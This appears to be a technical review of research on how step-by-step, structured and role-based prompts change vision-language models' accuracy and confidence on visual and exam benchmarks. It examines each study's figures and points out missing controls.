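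Jin and colleagues tested 14 models that do not reason at length by default, including GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, on a wider range of tasks. On average, step-by-step prompting raised performance by 6.1% in mathematics, 4.9% on questions about several images and 2.9% in science. It lowered performance by 4.8% in counting objects, 4.6% in locating objects in an image and 3.3% on questions that combine an image with general knowledge. These figures are probably percentage points. On logic puzzles and algorithmic problems, step-by-step prompting tended to help larger models but often hurt smaller ones.

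Studies of individual models mostly agree. In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-4B both lost about four points on questions about charts and between two and four on CV-Bench, a test of detailed visual understanding. They lost about half a point or less on CLEVR, which asks about arrangements of simple objects, and that difference could easily be noise. *Learning to Group and Order* (2026) reports clear losses for Qwen2.5-VL on image, 3D and video questions, which were larger for the 3-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion one.

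*Decomposing Complex Visual Comprehension into Atomic Visual Skills for Vision Language Models* (Chae, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) introduces 5,163 questions meant to require almost no reasoning. Each question targets one of 36 basic skills needed to read a geometric diagram, such as judging whether two lines are parallel. With a step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 64%, while LLaVA-NeXT-13B's fell from 33% to 31% and LLaVA-NeXT-34B's fell from 38% to 33%. On most of the 36 skills, the prompt made no difference to accuracy or lowered it.

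Answer format probably did not cause these losses, because a second language model, GPT-4o mini, extracted each answer and compared it with the correct one. Chae and colleagues explain the losses by arguing that a person sees at a glance whether two lines are parallel, with no intermediate steps to write down.

Their preliminary experiment supports this. It used diagrams that combine several geometric facts, and models had to judge whether a statement about the diagram was true or pick the correct description. LLaVA-NeXT-34B, which had lost five points on single skills, gained nine here, from 60% to 69%. The questions required no mathematical reasoning, but checking a description against a diagram involves several observations, which the model can write down one by one.

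However, the division between looking and reasoning is not a reliable rule. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested four open models on four datasets: Oxford-IIIT Pet (identifying the breed of a cat or dog), OK-VQA (short questions that need outside knowledge), MathVista (mathematics problems with images) and the vision-only part of MMMU-Pro.

| Accuracy, % (answer only → with reasoning) | Oxford-IIIT Pet | OK-VQA | MMMU-Pro, vision-only | MathVista |
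|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 65.2 → 70.4 | 38.8 → 35.4 | 19.0 → 18.9 | 34.7 → 41.9 |
| InternVL3-9B | 63.1 → 65.5 | 54.3 → 43.0 | 28.9 → 29.8 | 63.7 → 62.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3 → 76.2 | 55.9 → 52.1 | 38.1 → 46.0 | 63.6 → 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.2 → 86.4 | 57.9 → 51.8 | 42.9 → 56.7 | 70.9 → 80.8 |

Welch and colleagues included the pet dataset as a control on which reasoning should hardly matter, but three of the four models gained two to five points. They prompted the models to think step by step and to describe briefly the cues they would use to choose an option. The second instruction may explain the gains, since naming ear shape or coat colour could well help to identify a breed.

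All four models lost accuracy on OK-VQA, InternVL3 by more than 11 points. Some of this loss may come from how the models worded their answers. OK-VQA has no answer options, and the prompt asks for the most common name in one or two words, so a model whose reasoning leads to a more precise term could miss the expected answer.

A single run can also make written reasoning look worse than it is because of chance. When Welch and colleagues sampled ten replies per question and took the majority answer, accuracy on OK-VQA rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points without reasoning and by 1.1 to 4.2 points with it. A long reply has more places where an unlucky choice of word can lead to a wrong answer, and voting removes some of these errors.

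### Overconfidence

The main subject of Welch and colleagues' paper is confidence, which they estimated in several ways. The simplest is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer. If this is a good measure, a tester can discard the answers with the lowest confidence and be left with mostly correct ones. To test how well a measure does this, they used the prediction rejection ratio:

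PRR = AR_unc / AR_orc

Calculating PRR means discarding answers from least to most confident and plotting the error rate along the way. AR_unc is the area between this curve and the curve for discarding answers at random. AR_orc is the same area for a perfect ordering, which discards every wrong answer first. PRR is AR_unc divided by AR_orc, so 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than random.

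Written reasoning made answer probabilities much less useful. For Qwen3-VL-8B, PRR fell from 0.43 to 0.22 on MathVista, even though accuracy rose by almost seven points. On the pet dataset, it fell from 0.71 to 0.23. Confidence rose for wrong answers as well as right ones. In one example, the model measured a two-inch length as three inches, and its confidence rose as its reasoning converged on three.

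Welch and colleagues call the cause implicit answer conditioning. The model's reasoning usually states or implies the final answer before the model gives it, so the answer is easy to predict from the text. A high probability then shows that the answer agrees with the reasoning, which may be wrong.

In a test on about 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the reasoning mentioned the answer, researchers blanked out every mention, kept the final answer fixed, and recalculated its probability. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.14 to 0.48, almost as high as without reasoning (0.50). Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is good evidence that repeating the answer inflates confidence, and a clear case of later text relying on earlier text. It does not show that reasoning makes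 answers worse, because the answers stayed the same throughout.

Agreement among ten sampled replies is a safer measure of confidence. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote out its reasoning, the PRR of this measure rose from 0.35 to 0.68 on MathVista and also rose on OK-VQA and MMMU-Pro, but it fell by half on the pet dataset.

Some models seem to settle on an answer even earlier. The paper on attention-guided fine-tuning reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B was highly confident in its answer before writing any reasoning. In such cases, the reasoning can do little except justify the answer.

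### The missing control

Most of these comparisons use two prompts, one that forbids written reasoning and one that requests it. The direct-answer prompt in MMMU-Pro tells the model to answer "directly with the option letter", and the one used by Welch and colleagues allows nothing except the answer. If accuracy is higher with the step-by-step prompt, it may be because requesting reasoning improved accuracy or because forbidding it reduced accuracy. Testers need a third prompt that neither requests nor forbids reasoning to distinguish these effects.

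*Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tests three prompts on GSM8K, a text-only set of grade-school arithmetic problems. All three ask for the answer in the form "The answer is X". The direct-answer prompt also forbids any reasoning or explanation. The format-only prompt has no instruction about reasoning, and the step-by-step prompt adds "Let's think step by step" to the format-only prompt.

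The model, LLaDA-8B, is a diffusion language model. It starts with a row of blank positions and can fill them in any order, so it may fix the answer before it has written the reasoning that appears above it. Yeom and colleagues also ran it with a restriction that let it fill only positions near the leftmost blank, which is closer to how most language models write. The accuracies below are for the first 247 questions:

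| Prompt | Replies with reasoning | Median length (tokens) | Accuracy, any order | Accuracy, near left-to-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer | 0% | 4 | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Format-only | 96.4% | 277 | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| Step-by-step | 100% | 284 | 72.9% | 87.4% |

The model reasoned in almost every reply unless the prompt forbade it. Removing that ban raised accuracy by 32 points with free ordering and by 39 points with the restriction. Adding "Let's think step by step" then lowered accuracy by about five points with free ordering and raised it by about three with the restriction. On another 1,069 questions, adding the phrase lowered accuracy by 2.6 points with free ordering and raised it by 0.7 with the restriction, a difference that could be zero. Comparing only the prompt that banned reasoning with the one that requested it would make the phrase appear to raise accuracy by 27 or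 42 points, though nearly all of that gain came from removing the ban.

The small loss with free ordering probably occurs only in diffusion models. With the step-by-step request, LLaDA-8B fixed its answer before most of its reasoning in 24.5% of replies, up from 15.9%. A model that writes from left to right can't do this, although it may settle on an answer internally.

The experiment used arithmetic problems without images, and written reasoning should help most on arithmetic, so the numbers do not transfer to vision-language models. The problem with the two-prompt design still applies to those models. The same effect may appear in *Promptception*, where the short prompt, which omitted the word "directly" and did not ask for reasoning, gave GPT-4o almost half of its largest gain on MMStar. However, that prompt also changed the answer format.

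A minimal prompt lets the model choose whether to reason step by step or give only the answer. On visual questions, a model might answer a question about parallel lines in one word and work through a tax calculation in ten lines. Its accuracy could then be higher than with either of the two usual prompts, so neither the direct-answer nor the step-by-step score is a safe estimate of its accuracy with a minimal prompt.

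### Models that reason by default

Reasoning mode makes the comparison harder still, because a model can reason even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Welch and colleagues gave the answer-only prompt to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason. On MMMU-Pro, it wrote an average of 1,879 tokens of reasoning before its answer. The ordinary version wrote an average of only 186 when asked to think step by step.

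| Qwen3-VL-8B (accuracy, %) | Ordinary, answer only | Ordinary, step by step | Thinking, answer-only prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9 | 52.1 | 56.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, vision-only | 38.1 | 46.0 | 56.6 |
| MathVista | 63.6 | 70.4 | 80.3 |

On the two datasets that need the most reasoning, the thinking version improved on the answer-only score by more than twice as much as the step-by-step prompt did. It also avoided the loss on OK-VQA. But the thinking version was trained differently, so the difference in scores may not come only from how it answers.

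Gemini 2.5 Flash allows a cleaner comparison because users can set how many tokens it may use for reasoning. When Chae and colleagues raised this limit from 0 to 1,024 tokens, its accuracy on their tests of basic visual skills rose from 66% to 71%. Step-by-step prompting had raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only two points and had lowered the LLaVA models' scores. So reasoning can help even with simple visual questions, at least in a model trained to do it.

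Training models to reason does not always improve them broadly. Jin and colleagues compared five open reasoning models with the models they were built from and found mostly marginal gains across the 12 tasks. They suspect that the training focused too much on mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gained much more, including 24.7% on algorithmic problems.

An instruction to reason step by step may have little effect on a model that already does so. Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OMIBench* on more than 1,000 science and mathematics Olympiad problems, each with several images. They found no statistically significant differences between several common step-by-step prompts. Prompts that switched explicit thinking on or off also made little difference. However, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL scored about 10 points higher than the ordinary one.

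Accuracy also rose almost steadily as Chen and colleagues raised the limit on reply length from 512 to 16,384 tokens. Part of this gain may have occurred because fewer replies reached the limit before giving an answer.

These problems are very hard (the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 50.5%), so prompts might matter more on easier ones. However, a model may not need to reason at all on many easier questions. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking could correctly answer 32.1% of a sample of 1,000 questions without first describing the image or reasoning about it.

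Researchers writing in 2026 therefore tend to use step-by-step prompting selectively. Jin and colleagues recommend deciding whether to use it based on the task. Welch and colleagues left out the step-by-step instruction when they tested the thinking model, so that differences would come from the model and not the prompt.

The prompt given to the ordinary model affects how large the thinking version's lead appears. Chen and colleagues cite a gain of less than five points on MathVista for the thinking version of Qwen3-VL over the ordinary one, while Welch and colleagues measured almost 17 points. The model sizes and settings may differ, but Welch and colleagues' answer-only prompt probably explains much of the gap, because it stopped the ordinary model from reasoning in writing. When they let that model reason, the thinking version's lead shrank to about 10 points.

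## Prescribing the steps: transcribe, describe, then solve

A structured prompt fixes the steps in advance, unlike a step-by-step prompt. A typical example, from *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026), requires a caption that also transcribes all the text in the image, then detailed reasoning, then a conclusion, each under its own heading. This is meant to make the model finish reading the image before it starts to reason.

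Each stage targets a different error and can also introduce new ones. For the block on the slope, the stages look like this:

| Stage | What the model should write | Error it should prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | the question and all four options | overlooking a value or a condition | a miscopied digit enters every later step |
| Describe | a slope of 30°, with the string parallel to it | solving the problem with a guessed angle | the model writes 60°, or omits the angle |
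| Reason | 2.0 × 9.8 × sin 30° = 9.8 N | skipping a step or using the wrong formula | correct working from a wrong description |
| Answer | "Answer: B" | a correct result that the harness can't read | the reply reaches its length limit first |

The question here is what the transcription and description stages add to written reasoning.

### Writing out the question

Yue and colleagues tested the transcription stage by running 13 models in MMMU-Pro's vision-only setting with two step-by-step prompts that differ mainly in the instruction to write out the question first.

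They also had each model copy out the question and options without solving anything, and compared the copy with the original:

Similarity = 1 − d(t₁, t₂) / max(|t₁|, |t₂|)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the two texts, |t| is the number of characters in a text t, and d is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other.

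| Model | Copying similarity (%) | Accuracy without transcription (%) | Accuracy with transcription (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.3 | 49.4 | 49.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7 | 43.6 | 44.4 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 35.6 | 35.2 | −0.4 |
| InternVL2-76B | 88.1 | 37.9 | 38.0 | +0.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 87.8 | 23.8 | 24.0 | +0.2 |
| InternVL2-40B | 85.5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | +3.2 |
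| InternVL2-8B | 85.2 | 24.6 | 25.4 | +0.8 |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.1 | 24.1 | 25.0 | +0.9 |
| Idefics3-8B | 68.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 | +1.5 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 67.0 | 21.1 | 24.2 | +3.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 62.0 | 20.0 | 19.2 | −0.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 51.1 | 12.8 | 14.5 | +1.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 36.6 | 14.3 | 14.6 | +0.3 |

The average change is +0.9 points, and 11 of the 13 models did better with the instruction. If the instruction had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The instruction may therefore help slightly, but the 13 results are not independent, because several models come from the same families and all answered the same questions.

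Yue and colleagues attribute the small effect to capable models already extracting the text without being told to. Their analysis of 60 GPT-4o errors supports this. Reasoning errors made up 46%, and reading text was not the main problem even among the perception errors. LLaVA-OneVision-72B copied text almost as well as InternVL2-76B but scored 14 points lower, so something other than reading lowered its score.

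The design of the test probably also kept the effect small. A model that is thinking step by step may restate the question anyway, so the extra instruction would change little. GPT-4o's replies in the vision-only setting contained a lot of description in place of analysis.

A model can score high on copying similarity and still misread an important part of the question. The question text in the physics example has 125 characters, so a model that copies "2.0 kg" as "1.0 kg" still scores above 99%, but correct working then leads to 4.9 N and option A. The copying test's instructions also excluded text inside figures, so the test did not measure whether models could read a label such as "30°".

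The comparison also shows that MMMU-Pro's published vision-only scores came from the prompt that asks for transcription. For all 13 models, the published score equals the score with transcription, even for the two models that did better without it. Anyone who compares these scores with results from a minimal prompt is therefore comparing results from different prompts.

### School exams as images

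EXAMS-V contains 20,932 multiple-choice questions, each given as an image, from school exams in many languages. ImageCLEF, an annual research competition, used it in 2025, and several teams published their prompts.

Krazheva, Markova and colleagues (2025), in *ContextDrift at ImageCLEF 2025 Multimodal Reasoning*, compared two long prompts. They wrote the first by hand as a numbered list of steps, such as examining the image, extracting the question and then the options, and looking for tables and diagrams. GPT-4o wrote the second, which casts the model as an expert in high-school questions and supplies details such as the subject and grade in JSON. Both require the answer to be a single capital letter with no explanation.

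The choice between the two prompts made little difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and otherwise equal settings, the second prompt scored 0.3 points higher on the 347 English validation questions, or 1.7 points higher when both prompts included a solved example. On the 400 Bulgarian questions, it scored 0.25 points (one question) lower, with or without the example.

The thinking budget, Gemini's adjustable limit on reasoning tokens, mattered far more. These results are for the first prompt without a solved example:

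| Thinking budget (tokens) | English accuracy (%) | Bulgarian accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9 | 89.3 |
| 1,024 | 57.9 | 96.0 |
| 8,192 | 79.0 | 97.0 |
| Unlimited | 79.0 | 96.3 |

One likely reason is that the prompt lists the steps but forbids the model to write anything except a letter. The model can therefore carry out the steps only in its reasoning before the reply, and a reasoning budget of zero leaves no room for that. Krazheva and colleagues did not test a prompt without the list, so the list may have had no effect.

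They also suggest that too much thinking can hurt, because biology accuracy fell from 85% with 8,192 tokens to 79% with an unlimited budget. But the English set has only 47 biology questions, so the drop is three questions. There is much stronger evidence for the gain in physics, where accuracy on 100 questions rose from 60% with 1,024 tokens to 86% with an unlimited budget.

Yan, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Prompt Ensemble Reasoning for MultimodalReasoning*, gave GPT-4.1 three prompts and took the majority answer. The base prompt asks the model to identify the question, options and visuals and then answer. The second lists transcription and step-by-step analysis as stages, and the third tells the model it is a master of science exams. All three ask for only a letter, so the second prompt has the same conflict of prescribing steps but forbidding the model to write them out.

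The second prompt, which is the step-by-step one, scored 48% on the validation set by itself, while the majority vote scored 61%. Yan and colleagues do not report separate scores for the other two prompts because the cost of GPT-4.1 ruled out a full comparison. One of those two probably scored higher than the step-by-step prompt, because three prompts that each scored 48% on four-option questions, with independent errors and ties broken at random, would reach only about 56% by majority vote.

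Another model, Qwen-VL-Plus, scored only 15% with the second prompt. Random guessing on questions with three to five options would score at least 20%, so the prompt probably disrupted the format of the model's answers as well as its ability to solve the questions.

*MSA at ImageCLEF 2025 Multimodal Reasoning* (Ahmed, Younes and colleagues, 2025), by the winning team in the multilingual track, compares two prompts on a single model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.9% on the English validation set with a long descriptive prompt and 57.1% with a strict letter-only prompt, a difference of four questions out of 347. The paper's abstract credits prompt design with a rise from 55.9% to 61.7%, but most of this rise came from switching to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

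A fourth entry, described in *Enhancing Multilingual VQA with Structured Prompts and Vision-Language Alignment* (Yao, Niu and colleagues, 2025), used a three-step prompt with a Qwen model and scored 43.8%, against 27.0% for the organisers' baseline. The gap does not measure the effect of the prompt's structure, because the team compared its whole system with the baseline and tried no other prompt.

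### Transcripts from another program

Some teams ran text-recognition software on the image and added its output to the prompt. This changes the information the model receives, whereas a transcription stage only asks the model to write down what it reads. The results still show when a transcript helps and how a bad one can affect the model's answers.

Krazheva and colleagues found that a transcript helped the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its accuracy on the Bulgarian questions rose from 78.8% to 88.8% with one text-recognition program and to 90.3% with another. On the English questions, it rose from 49.3% to 56.5% with the first program and to 51.9% with the second. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the effect was inconsistent, ranging from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 1.7.

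A year later, the same kind of addition substantially lowered accuracy. In *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*, Basem and Christlein (2026) added transcripts to the prompt and told the models to use them only as supporting evidence. On 1,117 test questions, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 55.4% for a version of Qwen3.6-27B and from 57.7% to 51.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The transcripts contained repeated fragments, broken formulas and incomplete option labels, often in the wrong order.

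Basem and Christlein took each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to E immediately after the prompt. The models therefore couldn't compare the transcript with the image in writing, which may have made the damage worse. Even so, the results suggest that a transcript helps a model that reads poorly and can mislead one that already reads well. A model's own transcription is likely to contain fewer broken formulas, but it can't correct text the model misreads.

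### Describing the figure

Ahmed and colleagues give an example of a wrong description leading to a wrong answer. One exam question shows a heart with two labelled vessels and asks which carry oxygenated blood. Gemini 2.5 Flash described vessel X as running from the right ventricle to the lungs, which would make its blood deoxygenated, and chose B. The team's full system correctly described X as bringing oxygenated blood back from the lungs and chose D.

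In that system, one model describes the image, a second checks the description, and a third answers from the text alone, so the third can't recover from a bad description. A structured prompt given to one model keeps the image in the input throughout, so the model could still correct a bad description, although it may rely on what it has already written.

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) measured how often descriptions are right and what happens afterwards, using 209 visual puzzles made from pictures of real objects, such as choosing the next image in a sequence. The model was told to describe the puzzle as if to someone who can't see it, without inferring the rule, and then to reason and answer. GPT-5.2 judged each description against a human-verified reference, and its judgements agreed with human ones in 92.8% of cases.

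| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Descriptions judged correct (%) | Accuracy after a correct description (%) | Accuracy after a failed description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 26.8 | 12.0 | 52.0 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7 | 62.2 | 69.2 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0 | 84.7 | 88.1 | 88 |

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues emphasise that a correct description is not enough, since the three strongest models still got 9% to 12% of correctly described items wrong. The last column, which can be calculated from the other three, may be more informative about the prompt. After a failed description, the three older models scored no better than guessing, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were as accurate as they were after a correct one.

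This suggests that the two newer models did not depend on their written descriptions. Both ran in a reasoning mode, so they could have worked out the answer before writing the description. If so, the description in the visible reply is more a report than a step in the solution.

The evidence is limited because only 30 of Claude Opus 5's descriptions failed, along with 32 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 16 of GPT-4o's. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also warn that a description marked as failed may still have been good enough to solve the puzzle.

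They then gave three of the models the verified description along with the image. This raised accuracy by 10 to 42 points for LLaVA, 4 to 28 for Qwen2.5-VL and only 2 to 6 for GPT-4o, depending on the type of puzzle. These gains are a rough upper limit on what a better description could add for each model. A model that already describes images well has little to gain.

*Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses four prompts to separate the stages more fully. The first asks only for the final answer. The second asks for the visual facts but forbids answering the question, and the third supplies the true facts without the image and asks for the answer. The fourth asks the model to report the facts and then answer. A model could pass the second and third tests but fail the fourth, which would mean the fault lies in connecting the stages.

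### A calculation in four fixed steps

Some structured prompts also prescribe how to do the calculation. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuantiPhy*, tested this on questions about moving objects in short videos. Each question supplies one real measurement, such as an object's size, and asks for another, such as its speed. Their chain has four steps:

1. Measure the known property in pixels.
2. Work out the scale between pixels and real units.
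3. Measure the requested property in pixels.
4. Convert it to real units.

Suppose a video shows a car that is 4.0 m long. If the car is 200 pixels long and moves at 700 pixels per second, the scale is 0.02 m per pixel and the speed is 14 m/s. If the model measures the length as 150 pixels instead, the scale becomes 0.0267 m per pixel and the calculated speed is 18.7 m/s, a third too high, even though all the later arithmetic is correct.

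The answers are numbers, so Li and colleagues used a score that gives partial credit, mean relative accuracy:

MRA = (1/10) × Σ 1( |ŷ − y| / |y| < 1 − θ ), for θ = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, 0.95

ŷ is the model's answer and y is the correct one. The function 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of ten increasingly strict tolerances that the answer meets. The speed of 18.7 m/s meets six of them and scores 0.6.

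On 161 questions, the chain lowered the score of most of the 21 models. The text of the paper counts three models that improved and 19 that got worse, which adds up to 22. The results table shows three improvements and 18 declines. The median change was −11.2 points. These are some of the results:

| Model (MRA, %) | Direct question | Four-step chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 49.8 |
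| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8 | 22.4 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 53.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.4 | 25.9 |
| Fuyu-8B | 14.3 | 21.1 |

ChatGPT-5's large gain is less impressive than it looks, because its score also rose, from 34.2 to 50.8, when Li and colleagues removed the video and left only the text. Something about asking the direct question with the video evidently lowered its score, and the chain may have helped mainly by avoiding that problem.

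Li and colleagues conclude that many models can't reliably solve the intermediate steps, so early errors carry through to the end. The arithmetic of such chains is unforgiving. If each step is right with probability p, the errors are independent, and the answer requires all n steps to be right, the chance of a correct answer is pⁿ. For four steps that are each right 90% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

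A model that answers 70% of such questions correctly by another method would therefore lose accuracy by following the chain. For the chain to reach 90% accuracy overall, each step would have to be right about 97.4% of the time. The formula exaggerates the loss in some cases, because a model may notice an earlier mistake, and a small error loses only part of the mark under a score with partial credit.

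Even without the video, ChatGPT-5.1 scored 39.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46.1, presumably by estimating from general knowledge of how large and fast things are. The chain replaced such estimates with pixel measurements, which these models may be poor at making. It suits a program with exact coordinates better than a model that knows roughly how fast cars usually go.

Li and colleagues asked each step as a separate query, extracted a number from the reply and passed it to the next step. A model that works through all four steps in one reply has more freedom to revise them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that prescribing steps can lower accuracy, but it does not measure how much accuracy is lost with an ordinary structured prompt.

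### A dialogue with human corrections

Syal, Prince and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result in *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education*. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 44 physics problems that require a figure, taken from the free OpenStax textbooks. The models solved 98 of the 132 cases, or 74%.

For the 34 failures, the researchers used a three-step dialogue. The model first described the figure. A researcher then corrected any visual details it had misidentified, such as the direction of a force, without giving hints about the physics. Finally, the model solved the problem. This fixed 28 of the 34 errors and raised the number of correct answers to 126 of 132, or 95%.

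It would be easy to read this as a gain of 21 points from asking for a description first. The study can't support that reading, for several reasons:

- The baseline prompt was already detailed. It cast the model as an expert physics professor and told it to solve the problem "step-by-step", writing the key equation, substituting numbers and then computing.
- A person supplied correct information. A structured prompt has no one to fix the description.
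- Only failed cases got a second attempt. The dialogue could turn wrong answers into right ones, but it had no chance to spoil any of the 98 correct answers.
- The study describes no control in which the models simply tried the failed problems again with the original prompt.

Retrying failed problems can raise accuracy even without any dialogue. If a model had a 74% chance of solving any problem on any attempt, one plain retry of its failures would raise its accuracy to about 93% (0.74 + 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.93). Real models tend to repeat their mistakes on hard problems, so a plain retry would probably fix fewer failures than this. But without a plain-retry control, we can't tell how many of the 28 corrections came from the dialogue.

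The dialogue fixed all 17 errors that Syal and colleagues had classified as visual, but only four of the nine in which the model had misunderstood the situation or applied the wrong physics. This fits the view that the models knew the physics for most of these problems but had misread the figure. It also supports checking a model's description of the figure before relying on its answer. A teacher or student can do this, but an automated benchmark usually can't.

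### Minimal and structured prompts on the same items

None of the results above compares a minimal prompt with a full structured prompt for a current model on identical items. MMMU-Pro tests only one stage separately, using models from 2024. The EXAMS-V comparisons either compare one elaborate prompt with another or report only some of the scores. *QuantiPhy* uses a direct question as its baseline, but its chain spreads the steps over several queries.

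Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues come close with two of the 2026 models. Besides the describe-then-solve prompt, they ran a prompt that asks only for reasoning and an answer on all 395 real-object puzzles in the three categories from which they drew the 209. Pooling those categories gives the following:

| Model | Reasoning and answer, 395 puzzles (%) | Describe, then solve, 209 of them (%) |
|---|---|---|
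| GPT-4o | 61 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 79 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87 | 91 |

Accuracy is higher with the structured prompt in every comparison, but the two prompts were tested on different sets of puzzles. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues selected the 209 puzzles because text could describe them fully, and such puzzles may be easier for a language model. Testing the simpler prompt on the same 209 puzzles would show how much of the gap comes from the prompt rather than the choice of puzzles. Because the simpler prompt already asks for reasoning, that test would measure only what the description adds, not the full difference from a minimal prompt.

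The designs of other benchmarks could supply part of the answer. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) includes step-by-step prompting and a two-stage method in its tests of models such as GPT-5 and o3. In the two-stage method, the model describes the relevant differences between two images, then receives the images again with its description and answers the question. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) gives open models direct-answer, step-by-step and structured prompts. However, a gain over the direct-answer prompt would overstate the benefit of prescribing the steps, because that prompt doesn't let the model write out its reasoning.

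## Adding context, roles and hints, and changing single words

Adding a rule, a definition, a hint or a worked example to a prompt gives the model new facts, unlike telling it to describe a figure before solving the problem. A higher score with these additions may therefore mean only that the test became easier.

### Layout, roles and hints in LEVANTE-bench

Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, compare vision-language models with children aged 5 to 12 on six tasks. These are mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, mental rotation, matrix reasoning (choosing the missing picture in a 3 × 3 pattern) and theory of mind (questions about what characters in a story believe or feel). Before the main experiments, they tried many prompts on mostly small open models. They built the prompts from phases, which they tested alone and in combination:

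| Phase | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing: the question and an instruction to reply in JSON, a structured text format |
| 1 | a clearer layout with labelled options |
| 2 | a better program for reading the replies, with no change to the prompt |
| 3 | a system message with an expert role, such as "You are a visual vocabulary expert" |
| 4 | hints, such as advice about mirror images for mental rotation |
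| 5 | instructions to reason step by step |

The best and worst prompts were often far apart. The number in each model's name below is its size in billions of parameters.

| Task | Model | Baseline (%) | Best prompt (%) | Worst prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen 0.8B | 29.6 | 57.0, step by step | 27.9, worked examples |
| Vocabulary | Qwen 0.8B | 71.8 | 84.1, all phases | 48.2, step by step |
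| Sentence understanding | Qwen 0.8B | 36.4 | 43.4, layout | 26.3, step by step |
| Theory of mind | InternVL 4B | 45.9 | 59.5, role and an "anchor" | 40.5, hints |
| Matrix reasoning | InternVL 2B | 38.0 | 41.8, layout and hints | 17.7, expert role |
| Matrix reasoning | InternVL 8B | 44.3 | 57.0, layout and expert role | 44.3, baseline |

On matrix reasoning, the expert role lowered InternVL 2B's accuracy by 20.3 points, while Tan and colleagues credit it with raising InternVL 8B's by 12.7. The evidence for the gain is weaker, because the 8B model's best prompt also changed the layout. With the role, InternVL 2B scored 17.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the role may have disrupted the form of its answers as well as its reasoning.

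These tests were also small. The matrix-reasoning percentages are all consistent with a set of 79 items, so the gain would be ten questions and the loss sixteen. The table shows the extremes among many prompts, and with so few items, chance alone would make some prompts score several points above or below the baseline.

Step-by-step instructions lowered the accuracy of models with under two billion parameters by 23.5 points on vocabulary, 10.1 on sentence understanding and 7.6 on matrix reasoning. Part of this loss came from scoring, because the models often reached their token limit before giving a readable answer. But the same instructions nearly doubled Qwen 0.8B's accuracy on mathematics, from just above guessing to 57.0%.

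Hints did little to improve skills the models lacked. After Tan and colleagues corrected for a preference for one answer position, no prompt reliably raised any of the tested models above chance on mental rotation. On theory of mind, hints lowered InternVL 4B's accuracy by 5.4 points, apparently two questions out of 37.

The effects of separate phases did not add up either, so a tester who measures each phase alone can't safely predict how the whole prompt will perform. On sentence understanding, Qwen 0.8B scored 35.4% with all the phases together, eight points less than with the layout change alone. On vocabulary, the full combination gave the best result, even though it included the step-by-step instructions that had greatly lowered accuracy on their own.

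To choose one prompt for the main experiments, Tan and colleagues ran eight prompts on five models and all six tasks. They then looked for the prompt with the best worst case:

P* = the prompt P that maximises min over M of A(M, P)

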